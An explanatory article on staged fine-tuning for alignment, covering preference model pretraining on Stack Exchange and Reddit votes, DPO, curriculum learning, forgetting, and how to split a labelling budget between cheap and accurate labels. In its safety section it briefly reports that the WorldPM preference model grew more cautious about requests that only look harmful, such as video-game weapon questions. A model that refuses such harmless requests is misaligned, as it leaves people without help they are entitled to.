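# Staged fine-tuning for alignment: large cheap datasets first, small high-quality datasets last

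## What is staged fine-tuning, and in what sense is the first data easy?

Staged fine-tuning means training a language model on two or more datasets one after another instead of on a mixture of them. Usually the first stage uses a large, cheap dataset that contains many errors, and the second uses a small one that people have prepared carefully. The method appeals to researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems behave as people want, because careful human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, while millions of rough substitutes exist online.

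Forum votes are one such substitute. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, used them to train models that judge which of two texts people would prefer. The first stage used 5.8 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, along with 1.1 million pairs from the discussion site Reddit and 1.4 million from Wikipedia's edit history. No one had to label these pairs by hand. A Stack Exchange answer scored log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to a whole number, plus one if the asker had accepted it. The higher-scoring answer counted as better, so an answer with two upvotes beat an answer with one. The Wikipedia pairs matched a passage containing suspected vandalism with the version an editor restored. The second stage used far smaller datasets, typically thousands to tens of thousands of pairs, such as article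 summaries that trained workers had ranked. Askell and colleagues call the first stage preference model pretraining, and hoped it would help models learn more from each human comparison.

### From predicting text to predicting preferences

Before fine-tuning, developers pretrain a model to predict the next word or word fragment across a vast body of text. Pretraining gives the model knowledge but doesn't settle how the model should use it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A model should know about the misconception but not assert it in half of its answers. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest remedy. Developers collect examples of the output they want, either full answers or just correct labels, and train the model to give that output a higher probability.

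Good answers take effort to write, and people can often choose between two answers more easily than they can compose one. A preference pair records such a choice: two responses to the same prompt, with a label saying which is better. From many pairs developers train a preference model, also called a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number r, the score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. If response A has score r_A and response B has score r_B, then

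P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Training minimises −log sigmoid(r_better − r_worse), averaged over the pairs. A pair that the model already separates by 3 points adds a loss of about 0.05, while a pair that it ranks the wrong way round by 3 points adds about 3.05, so training mostly corrects the pairs that the model still gets wrong.

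In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes responses, the preference model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty with weight β keeps the language model close to the reference model, a fixed copy of the language model from before RLHF. Without the penalty, the language model could start producing kinds of text that the preference model scores inaccurately.

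Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, pursues the same goal without a separate preference model. Their derivation starts from the best possible solution to the RLHF problem. That solution gives each response its probability under the reference model, multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for r shows that the score equals β times the log of the ratio between the new probability and the reference probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Two responses in a pair share their prompt, so the extra term cancels in r_A − r_B. Putting the rest into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the DPO loss for one pair:

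loss = −log sigmoid( β × [ log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ] )

Here x is the prompt, y_w the preferred response and y_l the rejected one (w for "win", l for "lose"). π(y | x) is the probability the model in training gives response y after prompt x, and π_ref(y | x) is the reference model's probability for the same response. The logarithms are natural. β is the penalty weight from RLHF, and a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference model.

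DPO thus raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and it measures both changes from the reference model. At the first step, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so the bracket is zero and every pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.69. For the second stage of a staged DPO run, developers can keep the original reference model or replace it with the model that the first stage produced. The replacement is part of Curri-DPO, an earlier method that *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) describes and builds on.

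### What "easy" can mean

People often describe staged training as a move from easy data to hard data. "Easy" and "hard" may describe the label, the pair or the problem.

Sometimes "easy" means cheap to label. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) had a small language model label tens of thousands of questions. Such weak labels are often wrong. A larger model was trained on them and then on a separate set of accurately labelled questions. The questions in both stages came from the same tasks, so those in the first stage had less accurate labels but were no simpler.

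In work on preference pairs, "easy" more often means that one response is obviously better. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) subtract the rejected response's rating from the preferred response's rating and call a pair easy when this margin is large. Many pairs are not easy by this standard. In UltraFeedback, a popular dataset of about 61,000 pairs with ratings from language models, roughly half have a margin below one point.

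"Easy" can also describe the problem itself. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, sorted questions by school grade, expert rating, number of reasoning steps and four other measures. They counted school maths problems with two or three steps as easy and those with six to eleven as hard.

"Easy first" can mean starting with cheap labels or with simple problems, and the two tend to have opposite effects on label quality. Hase and colleagues point out that hard problems cost more to label and attract more labelling errors. On specialised physics questions, even people who hold or are studying for a doctorate can get as many as 40% wrong. Training that starts with simple problems therefore tends to start with the cleanest labels, whereas training that starts with forum votes starts with the noisiest.

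A wide margin between two responses does not mean the prompt is simple. Curri-DPO takes four ranked responses to one prompt and pairs the best with each of the others. The pair with the worst response counts as easy, the pair with the third as medium, and the pair with the second as hard, though the prompt is the same in all three. Across whole datasets, Li, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, found almost no correlation between the complexity of the prompt and the clarity of the preference (0.12 on UltraFeedback and 0.08 on OpenAssistant, another preference dataset). They measured complexity indirectly, by how much a model's sampled responses to a prompt vary in predictability, but this measure agreed fairly well with human ratings of 500 prompts.

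The price of a label does not determine the margin either. Wikipedia vandalism pairs cost as little as Stack Exchange pairs separated by a single upvote, but the better text in a vandalism pair should usually be obvious. A narrow margin also doesn't mean that the label is wrong. Developers often discard narrow-margin pairs as noise, but Pang and colleagues got better results when they kept those pairs and used SFT on the preferred response alone.

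Human labels don't guarantee clean data either. Kumar and colleagues had a language model check PKU-SafeRLHF, a widely used safety dataset, and it judged 82.2% of the preferred responses unsafe. The preferred response in a pair is only the safer of the two, so training on a correct label can still push a model towards a harmful answer.

In practice, second stages often change several of these properties at once. *MinerU2.5-Pro* (2026), about a model that turns document pages into structured text, describes a second stage built on 192,000 expert-labeled samples that are hard for the model. If the model improves after such a stage, the staged run alone cannot show whether the improvement came from the difficulty of the samples or the quality of the labels.

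### Order or just more data?

If a model trained in both stages beats a model trained only on the small dataset, the order may be the reason, or the extra data might have helped in any order. To find out which, the staged model must also be compared with a model trained on a mixture of both datasets. Showing that staging works requires both comparisons, the first to test whether the large dataset helps and the second to test whether the order does.

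Staged training and the control experiments used to test it are older than alignment research. *Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009) popularised the name "curriculum" for ordering training examples, usually from easy to hard. Bengio and colleagues taught a small neural network to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart, starting with only squares, circles and equilateral triangles. Networks that spent the first half of the maximum training time on these regular shapes made fewer errors than networks trained only on the full range of shapes, and fewer than a network trained on both sets combined. The settings had been tuned for the runs without a curriculum, which strengthens the result.

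Their formal definition of a curriculum, however, only adds examples, so training ends on the most varied set. Staged fine-tuning drops the large dataset and ends on a narrow one, so evidence for curricula does not necessarily apply to it. The word "easy" was already ambiguous in that paper, where other experiments used it to mean examples with less noise or examples far from the boundary between two classes.

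In language processing, the idea became intermediate-task training. In *Sentence Encoders on STILTs*, Phang, Févry and Bowman (2018) trained on a large labelled dataset between pretraining and a small target task. They ran both controls in one case, where the target task was RTE, which is to decide whether one text follows from another and has 2,500 training examples. The large dataset was MNLI, which has 393,000 examples of much the same task.

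| Training of an early GPT model | Accuracy on RTE |
|---|---|
| RTE alone | 54.2% |
| MNLI and RTE mixed | 68.6% |
| MNLI, then RTE | 70.4% |
| MNLI and RTE mixed, then RTE | 67.5% |

Staging beat training on the small dataset alone by 16.2 points, and the mixture beat it by 14.4. The 1.8-point difference is five questions on RTE's development set of 277. Even that may overstate the advantage of staging, because the mixture drew examples in proportion to the size of each dataset. An RTE example came up only about once in 160 draws, and a mixture that favoured RTE might have done better. Phang and colleagues chose this case because it was among their largest improvements, and they did not present it as a thorough study of mixing.

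The version closest to the forum-vote recipe comes from machine translation. In *Denoising Neural Machine Translation Training with Trusted Data and Online Data Selection*, Wang, Watanabe and colleagues (2018) trained a model on about 300 million noisy English-French sentence pairs from the web and then on 5,500 trusted pairs. The second stage raised its score on a news test from 31.6 to 34.0 BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. The same stage added nothing to a model whose first dataset was already fairly clean, which stayed at 36.2. They also scheduled the web data by estimated noise. A run that moved towards the cleanest pairs reached 35.2, and a run that moved towards the noisiest reached 32.6. The same order now appears in pretraining. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes a run that began with diverse data and switched mainly to high-quality sources, such as Wikipedia,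 after 60% of training.

Staged and mixed runs differ in more than the order of their data. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) describes the standard practice of starting a new schedule for the learning rate, which controls the size of each training update, when the second stage begins. Developers also reset the optimiser, the algorithm that computes the updates, which erases its running averages of earlier updates. Anyone who compares staged and mixed runs without accounting for these changes could wrongly attribute their effects to the order of the data.

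### The cost of moving on

Training on one dataset after another risks catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learned behaviour when a model trains on new data. Mixing the datasets largely avoids this. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes an experiment by McCloskey and Cohen that helped bring the problem to notice in 1989. Their network first learned to answer perfectly the 17 sums that add one to a single digit, such as 1 + 1 and 9 + 1. It then trained on the 17 sums that add two. Within five rounds of the new sums, its accuracy on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. After five more rounds it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round the network could not answer any of the old sums. The same connection weights stored both sets of sums, so the changes that fitted the new ones overwrote the old.

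That network was tiny, and its second stage contained nothing from the first. Developers now often lower the learning rate in the second stage and add replay, which means mixing some first-stage data back in. *MinerU2.5-Pro* does both and varies the amount of replay by task. For page layout analysis, the second stage has six new hard samples for every replayed one. For text recognition, where hard samples are scarce, it has fifty replayed samples for every new one. About 98% of the second-stage text recognition data therefore comes from the first stage, and at that ratio staging differs from mixing only in degree.

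## Does training on public votes first reduce the human feedback a preference model needs?

Training on public votes first reduces the human feedback needed when the preference model is large and the human dataset is small. A model with more than about a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) learns more from its first few thousand human comparisons if it has already trained on forum votes. This benefit shrinks as developers collect more comparisons, and some of the strongest open preference models of 2025 had no separate forum-vote stage.

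### The three-step recipe

Askell and colleagues added preference model pretraining (PMP) between ordinary pretraining and training on human comparisons. They tried it on seven language models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and compared them with models of the same sizes that had skipped PMP. During PMP, each model went through the forum data once, at a tenth of the pretraining learning rate. For the human comparisons, they used a hundredth of the pretraining rate.

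A Reddit pair consisted of two comment threads that were identical up to the last comment, and the thread whose last comment had more upvotes counted as better. The researchers drew these threads only from forums they judged high quality. They left out AmItheAsshole, where users judge one another's behaviour, because it overlaps with one of their tests of moral judgement. A model trained on it might have scored well on that test only because it had seen similar cases.

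The PMP loss for one pair has two parts:

loss = log(1 + e^(r_bad − r_good)) + language-modelling loss on the better text

The first part is the Bradley-Terry loss written another way. The second trains the model to predict the better text word by word, as in pretraining. Askell and colleagues found that the two worked much better together than separately. With the first part alone, PMP helped when human comparisons were very scarce, but as their number grew, the model did worse than one that had skipped PMP. With the second part alone, the model did about as well as one without PMP, so reading more forum text does not explain the gain. They guess that votes alone teach a model trivial cues, such as the length of a text, and that also predicting the text makes it learn more about the content.

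The final step used seven datasets, one at a time. Learn to Summarize is the set of ranked article summaries. HellaSwag asks for the most sensible continuation of a described event. The other five come from a collection called Ethics and ask, for example, whether an action is morally acceptable. With 500 training pairs, PMP clearly raised average accuracy for models above about 1 billion parameters but had no visible benefit for smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still gained, but less.

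Only one of the seven datasets, Learn to Summarize, closely resembles the comparisons that developers collect for RLHF. The other six have an answer marked as correct, so the average mostly measures how well a model learns from any small labelled dataset. No run mixed the votes with the final dataset, so the experiments show that votes help, but not whether they have to come first.

### Binarisation, and what the model has to unlearn

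The votes worked better after a change of format. Suppose answer A has more votes than answer B. In the ranked format this gives one training pair, A over B. Askell and colleagues replaced it with two:

- GOOD:A over BAD:A
- BAD:B over GOOD:B

Each of the two new pairs contains the same text twice, with a different label in front of each copy. The model learns whether a text deserves the label GOOD, and no pair directly trains it to score A above B. The researchers call this binarisation. It doubles the number of pairs without adding information, and the model learns less detail about the order of the answers. Even so, it raised accuracy after the final step by an average of about 5 points with 500 human pairs and about 2 points with 5,000, across datasets that varied a good deal.

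The result surprised some of the researchers, who suggested that ranked votes teach the model a complete ordering of texts, which may differ greatly from the ordering in the human dataset. For instance, people who vote on programming answers might reward thorough explanations, while people who judge summaries want short ones. The model then has to unlearn the first ordering before it can learn the second. Binarised votes teach a less strict ordering, so the model has less to unlearn.

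To test this idea with meaningless texts, Askell and colleagues put the 676 two-letter combinations from AA to ZZ in a random order, which served as the true ranking. They made four scrambled copies of the ranking by swapping random symbols 10, 40, 160 or 640 times, and a fifth dataset that labelled the top half GOOD and the bottom half BAD. They trained one model on each dataset, then trained every model on pairs from the true ranking. The more scrambled the first ranking was, the more pairs a model needed in the second stage. With enough scrambling, a model did worse than one with no first stage. The GOOD/BAD dataset was about as useful as the ranking with 40 swaps.

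So a first stage with the wrong ranking can do harm, and a rough division into good and bad is safer than a detailed ranking that may not fit. If the votes agree closely with the later human judgements, the detailed ranking should be better, as it was with 10 swaps. The symbols are a weaker guide to real votes, because each symbol in the experiment was always GOOD or always BAD. On a forum, an answer with five votes is GOOD when paired with an answer that has two and BAD when paired with one that has nine. Binarised votes therefore keep some of the ranking, but they can also give the same answer contradictory labels, which did not happen with the symbols.

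Another experiment suggests that the first stage should resemble the second. Askell and colleagues kept the better text in each Reddit pair and replaced the worse text with a language model's output. Preference model pre-training (PMP) on these pairs helped much more on HellaSwag, and somewhat more on Learn to Summarize, than PMP on the original pairs. A language model wrote all the wrong answers in HellaSwag and many of the summaries in Learn to Summarize. Results were mixed on the Ethics datasets, which contain no machine-written text.

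The method was soon used in a real assistant. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) put all their preference models through PMP on the same mixture of Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, so their results don't show how much PMP contributed. Their main human dataset had about 140,000 comparisons. Workers chatted with a model and at each turn picked the more helpful of two responses, or the more harmful one when their task was to provoke bad behaviour. Training on votes had not removed the need for this feedback, since accuracy on the helpfulness data kept rising roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each doubling brought a similar small gain.

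### Fifteen million votes

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) repeated the idea on a much larger scale in *WorldPM*. They trained Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs they collected from Stack Exchange. They call both this first stage and the resulting models WorldPM, short for World Preference Modeling.

Stack Exchange was chosen after a trial that trained a separate 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each site. On RewardBench, which tests preference models on chat, reasoning and safety, the Stack Exchange model scored 84.4%, the Reddit model 77.0%, and the model trained on Quora, another question-and-answer site, 69.0%. A model trained only on Stack Exchange's mathematics board still scored 83.3%, so most of what a preference model learns from these votes does not depend on the topic.

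Wang and colleagues also checked whether close votes are too noisy to use. They trained separate models on pairs one or two votes apart and on pairs at least eleven votes apart, and concluded that the difference in votes does not matter. The average scores over five tests support this, at 70.3% for the close pairs and 70.7% for the distant ones. But training on the close pairs gave a score 5.3 points lower on RewardBench and 4.1 points higher on RM-Bench, which tests whether a model notices errors in content.

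WorldPM is trained on pairs of answers with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, without the GOOD and BAD labels used in binarisation. Wang and colleagues write that they follow the "binary" approach of 2021, but by "binary" they seem to mean only that the model chooses between two answers. By the 2021 definitions, WorldPM trains on ranked data, the format that had transferred less well, and its description doesn't mention a language-modelling loss either. It still improved later training. The Qwen models were far stronger to begin with than the 2021 models, which may have helped, as may the large number of votes. Without a binarised run for comparison, we can't tell from this work whether binarisation would still add anything at this scale.

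The second stage used one of three datasets: about 7,000 comparisons by trained annotators from HelpSteer2, about 100,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, or about 800,000 from a collection by the RLHFlow project. The table gives the accuracy of models trained on one of these datasets alone, followed by that of models that started from WorldPM. All figures include a correction for writing style.

| Model and test | HelpSteer2 (7,000) | UltraFeedback (100,000) | RLHFlow (800,000) |
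|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, OffsetBias (polished but wrong or off-topic responses) | 78.87 → 86.60 | 81.68 → 82.94 | 83.43 → 85.69 |
| 7B, RM-Bench maths | 70.70 → 75.99 | 72.12 → 75.71 | 76.56 → 80.43 |
| 7B, PPE instruction following | 58.81 → 57.34 | 57.42 → 57.03 | 62.09 → 62.38 |
| 7B, RewardBench safety | 90.68 → 94.53 | 91.76 → 89.46 | 90.88 → 92.03 |
| 72B, PPE coding | 70.50 → 78.76 | 75.02 → 79.46 | 82.28 → 82.39 |
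| 72B, PPE human preference | 64.76 → 66.68 | 65.12 → 66.94 | 68.14 → 68.93 |
| 72B, OffsetBias | 83.14 → 89.76 | 87.29 → 88.05 | 87.89 → 87.47 |
| 72B, RM-Bench maths | 72.78 → 77.69 | 73.72 → 77.79 | 87.81 → 86.20 |
| 72B, RMB harmlessness | 69.42 → 70.34 | 69.57 → 68.43 | 60.47 → 59.96 |

Across the 18 such tests in the full results, starting from WorldPM added an average of 2.6 points to the 7B model with HelpSteer2, 1.2 with UltraFeedback and 1.3 with RLHFlow. For the 72B model, the gains were 3.3, 1.4 and 0.3 points. The benefit mostly shrinks as the second dataset grows, and for the 72B model it almost disappears with RLHFlow's 800,000 pairs. Size may not be the only cause, since the three datasets also differ in their prompts and in how carefully people or machines labelled them.

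These figures also give a rough estimate of how much second-stage data the votes can replace. Without votes, the 72B model trained on 7,000 HelpSteer2 pairs beat the one trained on 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs on only 5 of the 18 tests. With votes first, it beat that same UltraFeedback model on 16. At 7B, the number of wins rose from 7 to 13. So for these models, votes plus 7,000 careful comparisons worked better on most tests than 100,000 pairs labeled by language models. But the 72B HelpSteer2 model with votes beat the one trained only on RLHFlow's 800,000 pairs on just 7 tests, and it lost on 7 of the 8 tests that have objectively correct answers.

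Votes helped least on safety. For the 72B model, Wang and colleagues report four safety results for each of the three datasets. Starting from WorldPM improved five of the twelve results, worsened six and left one unchanged. Most changes were about a point or less. A possible reason, they note, is that WorldPM became more cautious late in training about requests that only look harmful, such as questions about weapons in a video game. Developers who need a preference model mainly to recognise harmful responses have little reason to start with Stack Exchange.

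Wang and colleagues trained two 72B preference models on their own company's preference data, one of them starting from WorldPM, and used each to train an assistant with RLHF. The assistant trained with the WorldPM version scored higher than the other. On in-house tests, which outsiders cannot check, it scored 64.5 against 56.6 for coding and 78.1 against 73.5 for creative writing. The gains were smaller on public tests: 93.1 against 91.1 on Arena Hard, where a language model judges answers to difficult prompts, and 91.0 against 90.9 on AlpacaEval, a similar test.

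### Length, style and taste

Wang and colleagues also tested WorldPM as it trained on more votes, before any second stage. Its loss fell steadily on adversarial tests such as OffsetBias. On tests with objective answers, the 1.5B model did not improve on any, the 7B model improved on some and got worse on others, and the 72B model improved on all. This fits the 2021 finding that small models gain nothing from PMP, although the size at which models begin to benefit seems to depend on what the test measures.

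On subjective preferences, no model of any size showed this trend. As the models trained on more votes, their loss soon stopped falling and sometimes rose. This held for the choices of ordinary users on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and for the judgements of trained annotators in HelpSteer2 and of GPT-4. Starting from WorldPM still improved accuracy on Chatbot Arena choices after the second stage, by 0.6 to 1.9 points in all six comparisons.

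Part of the problem is style. Longer answers on Stack Exchange tend to get more votes, which is reasonable because they often reflect more effort. But early in training, the model relied on length more than the voters did. It chose correctly 82% of the time when the longer of two answers had more votes, but only 57% of the time when the shorter one did. As it trained on more votes, its accuracy stayed about the same on the first kind of pair and rose slowly on the second. The model learns to judge content from pairs in which the shorter answer wins, and it needs many of them.

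This pattern would make sense if votes first teach a model trivial cues, as Askell and colleagues suspected. They countered the problem with a language-modelling loss. Wang and colleagues appear to have overcome it with more data and larger models.

A model that relies less on length can look worse on a test whose judges like long responses. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues measured four features of each response: its length and its numbers of lists, headings and bold passages. They then computed

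adjusted difference = α × (difference in score) + β × (differences in style)

and chose α and β so that the adjusted difference predicted the test labels as well as possible. Every model thus gets the full benefit of knowing the judges' taste in style, and any remaining gap between two models must come from something else. The correction made little difference on HelpSteer2, whose annotators followed strict guidelines. It changed the results considerably for Chatbot Arena users and for GPT-4. After it, the 72B model did better than the 7B model on the first two sources of judgements, though still slightly worse on GPT-4's. Yet even then more votes did not reduce the loss, and Wang and colleagues leave this unexplained. They suspect that voters and judges disagree about other things as well.

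The correction also changes how large the benefit of the first stage appears. Without it, starting from WorldPM raised the 7B model trained on HelpSteer2 from 63.8% to 82.4% on OffsetBias, a gain of 18.6 points. With it, the gain was 7.7 points. More than half of the improvement on that test therefore came from better handling of length and formatting, and a simple statistical correction can supply much of that without any training on forum votes.

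The amount of first-stage training that seems best also depends on the judge's criteria. Wang and colleagues had WorldPM pick the best of 256 responses to each prompt, and it picked shorter responses as its training progressed. On Arena Hard, where the judge's instructions favor concise answers, results improved until about 10 million pairs. On AlpacaEval, where they don't, the 72B model did best after only 600,000 pairs. A developer using only AlpacaEval would have stopped the first stage far too early for Arena Hard.

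### Do large curated datasets make the votes unnecessary?

Developers can also filter cheap preference data before training on it. Wang and colleagues used an existing preference model to remove pairs in which it scored the less popular answer higher. Filtering the Quora data raised the RewardBench score from 69.0% to 85.4%. On Stack Exchange, where moderation is stricter, the score rose only from 84.4% to 84.9%. Models trained on the Stack Exchange pairs that the filter had rejected chose the worse response in RewardBench about 80% of the time or more, as if the labels were reversed.

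Wang and colleagues decided against filtering. They think the rejected votes express real human preferences, and that filtering only trains the new model to reproduce the old one's preferences. They may be right, but the experiment cannot settle the question, because they selected the pairs for disagreeing with a model that does well on such tests. For a developer who wants the old model's preferences, however, the rejected pairs are clearly harmful.

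Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) centred their approach in *Skywork-Reward-V2* on cleaning data. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. They prepared the data in two stages. In the first, people checked some of the pairs by hand, and language models labelled similar pairs using the human labels as examples. Over eight rounds, the researchers trained a preference model, looked for the kinds of pairs it got wrong and had more of those labelled, until they had about a million. In the second stage, language models and the preference models from the first stage checked the remaining millions of pairs without human help. The researchers then trained the final models on the curated pairs in a single stage, with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

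The best of these models that used only the curated pairs has 8 billion parameters and averaged 85.8% over seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open model in the comparison, which has 70 billion. Training on the discarded pairs as well, with their labels reversed, raised the average to 88.6%. The 8B model scored 77.3% on Chatbot Arena choices, while the 72B WorldPM model with 800,000 second-stage pairs scored 68.3% without the style correction. ArmoRM, an older model, scored 60.6% in one paper and 60.2% in the other on the same kind of data, so the two papers' figures should be roughly comparable. Some of the difference may arise because the public pairs resemble chatbot conversations more closely than Stack Exchange does.

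A developer who has such a dataset evidently does not need a forum-vote stage to get a strong preference model. Liu and colleagues did not try starting from votes, so votes might still add something. The WorldPM results make a large gain unlikely, because the 72B model gained only 0.3 points on average with 800,000 pairs. The case is less clear for smaller models, since the 7B model still gained 1.3 points with that many pairs.

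Cleaning was essential to this success. In an early version of the project, Liu and colleagues added 12 million uncurated pairs to their initial dataset, and the resulting model was no better than the initial one. Fifteen million raw Stack Exchange votes did help when they came before the second dataset. These results don't establish that noisy data helps only as a first stage, because the two collections are very different and neither project tried both arrangements on the same data.

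Curation did not remove the need for human feedback either. When Liu and colleagues compared ways of cleaning the data in the first round, language models working alone improved the preference model by 0.1 points and human checking improved it by 2.3. The gain also depended on how people worked. In a separate comparison, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4, while those who also had written criteria for each pair, search engines and tools for running code raised it to 74.2. Liu and colleagues used human effort to make a large, cheap dataset reliable, whereas PMP uses it on a small dataset that follows the cheap one.

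Other recent preference models also have a first training stage but use something other than votes in it. *GRAM* (2025) describes a model that first learns to write two responses to each prompt, which requires no preference labels, and then learns from labelled preferences which response is better. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), the pretrained preference model then trains on 150,000 examples, each with three responses that people ranked from best to worst. That is more human labelling than the 140,000 comparisons in Bai and colleagues' main dataset, so a pretraining stage is not always followed by a small dataset.

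Besides forums, chatbot conversations are now a large source of free human judgements, because users react to the answers they get. *WildReward* (2026) trains preference models directly on these conversations, with no annotated preference pairs, and reports that they match or beat conventional preference models on several benchmarks. Unlike votes on Stack Exchange answers, these reactions are to chatbot responses, which are what a preference model has to judge.

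## How should a fixed labelling budget be split between cheap and expensive labels?

Mallen and Belrose measured how the best mix of labels changes as the budget grows. Developers do best to buy only cheap labels when they have very little money and only accurate ones when they have plenty. In between, many cheap labels followed by a few accurate ones work better than either kind alone.

### Three ways to spend a budget

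Mallen and Belrose used questions with two possible answers from standard tests of reading, science and common sense. Their weak labels came from Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. They trained it on 8,000 correctly labelled examples of a task and then had it label up to 50,500 more. The strong model, Llama-3 8B, has 16 times as many parameters. They trained it first on the weak labels, then on accurate ones.

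In each stage, the researchers held back some labels to check the model's progress. They ended the stage after four checks in a row without a clear improvement and kept the best version. This early stopping limits how much a model copies the errors in its labels. The held-back labels counted towards the budget because a developer would have to buy them too.

An accurate label cost $1 and a weak one $0.10. These prices are fictional, and real expert labels can cost far more, but only the ratio matters. The table gives the best accuracy at each budget, averaged over three tasks. Guessing would score 50%.

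| Budget | Best share of weak labels | Accuracy | With two examples in the prompt | With accurate labels for the most uncertain questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% | 63% | 60% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% | 75% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% | 77% | 79% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% | 88% | 87% |

The shares in the second column are for the plain method, without the additions in the last two columns. Most accuracies varied by one to three points between runs.

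With a budget of $17 or $65, the best choice was to buy only weak labels. Mallen and Belrose call this the quantity-dominant regime. A budget of $65 buys 65 accurate labels or 650 weak ones. Sixty-five examples are too few to teach the model the task. The weak labels are right often enough to improve the model, and more of them would still help after the first 650.

At $257, the developer can buy enough weak labels to teach the model most of what such labels can teach, and still have money left. The remainder would not buy enough accurate labels to teach the task from scratch, but once the model has learned from the weak labels, each accurate label adds more than another ten weak ones would. Buying both is therefore worthwhile in this mixed regime. With a few thousand dollars, the developer reaches the quality-dominant regime and can buy enough accurate labels to teach the model nearly all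 it can learn from them, so spending on weak labels is a waste of money.

Weak labels lose their value as the budget grows because a small model tends to get the same sorts of question wrong every time. More of its labels repeat those errors, and the strong model learns them. In a variant of the method, cutting the price of weak labels from ten cents to one raised accuracy from 69% to 75% on a $65 budget, but accuracy stayed at 76% on a $257 budget. If the errors were random, they would average out over enough questions, and weak labels could remain the better purchase however large the budget. A label with a 70% chance of being right would then carry about 0.12 bits of information, so ten would carry 1.2 bits, slightly more than the one bit in an accurate label that costs the same as all ten.

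The $257 budget shows what a mixed purchase looks like. If 90% of the labels are weak, the average price of a label is

0.9 × $0.10 + 0.1 × $1 = $0.19

so $257 buys about 1,350 labels, of which roughly 1,220 are weak and 135 accurate. More than half of the money still goes on accurate labels. These numbers are only illustrative, because Mallen and Belrose give rounded shares. A true share of 85% would mean about 930 weak labels and 164 accurate ones, and a share of 95% would mean about 1,680 and 89. The best run may also have cost less than the full budget.

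The results for more expensive weak labels, at $0.50 each, help show how much the first stage adds. The best result on a $257 budget was 63%, and one option at that budget was to buy 257 accurate labels and nothing else. Those labels alone therefore reach at most 63%, whereas the mixed purchase reached 77% when weak labels had the lower price. At $1,025, accurate labels alone reached 80% and the mixture reached 82%, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. A weak first stage thus brings a large benefit only over a fairly narrow range of budgets.

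The end of that range depends on which tasks go into the average. In the paper's chart of five tasks, buying only accurate labels is best from $1,024 upwards. In the results for three tasks, the best purchase at $1,025 still includes 30% weak labels, and the share falls to zero only at $4,097. The two results differ little in spending, because a 30% share at $1,025 is about 420 weak labels, which cost $42, or 4% of the budget.

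Mallen and Belrose never trained the strong model on a mix of both kinds of label, and they never put the accurate labels first. Their results can therefore help a developer decide which labels to buy, but not whether to use them in stages.

### Prompts, uncertainty and larger models

Adding a few weakly labelled examples to the prompt provides part of the benefit of weak labels at almost no cost. Mallen and Belrose put two solved examples with weak labels before every question, then trained the model in the usual two stages. At a budget of $65, this raised accuracy from 70% to 75%. Using accurate labels instead of weak ones in the prompt made little difference, although the quality of the training labels mattered a great deal. The examples probably help by clarifying the task.

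Training on weak labels first may help for the same reason, and if so, the prompt makes that stage less necessary. With the two examples in the prompt, training on 257 accurate labels alone reached 73%, compared with 77% for the best mix of weak and accurate labels. The 73% result varied by ten points between runs, so the weak labels could have added anything from nothing to a considerable amount. But prompting with examples and no training scored 58% at best, and was the top method only at $5, which is too little to pay for any training.

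The last column of the table shows the results of uncertainty sampling, in which the researchers used accurate labels for the questions where the model's probability was closest to 50% after the first stage. This raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at $257 and made no difference at the other budgets. Developers have to pause between the stages to wait for the new labels. At $1,025, uncertainty sampling did best with 90% weak labels and the plain method did best with 30%, but both reached 82%, so the exact split may not matter much at that budget.

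The quality of the weak labels matters. When Mallen and Belrose replaced the small labelling model with one eight times larger, weak labels worked better on their own, and buying both kinds added less benefit.

They found the best splits by trying many, which a developer can't do before buying the labels. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) treats the choice as a planning problem with two kinds of human judgement at different prices. Each item gets one kind, the other or neither, with probabilities that depend on the item. The aim is to choose probabilities that minimise the variance of the final estimate while keeping the expected cost within the budget. Minimising variance is the right aim if both kinds of judgement are sound, but it doesn't protect against errors that cheap labels share.

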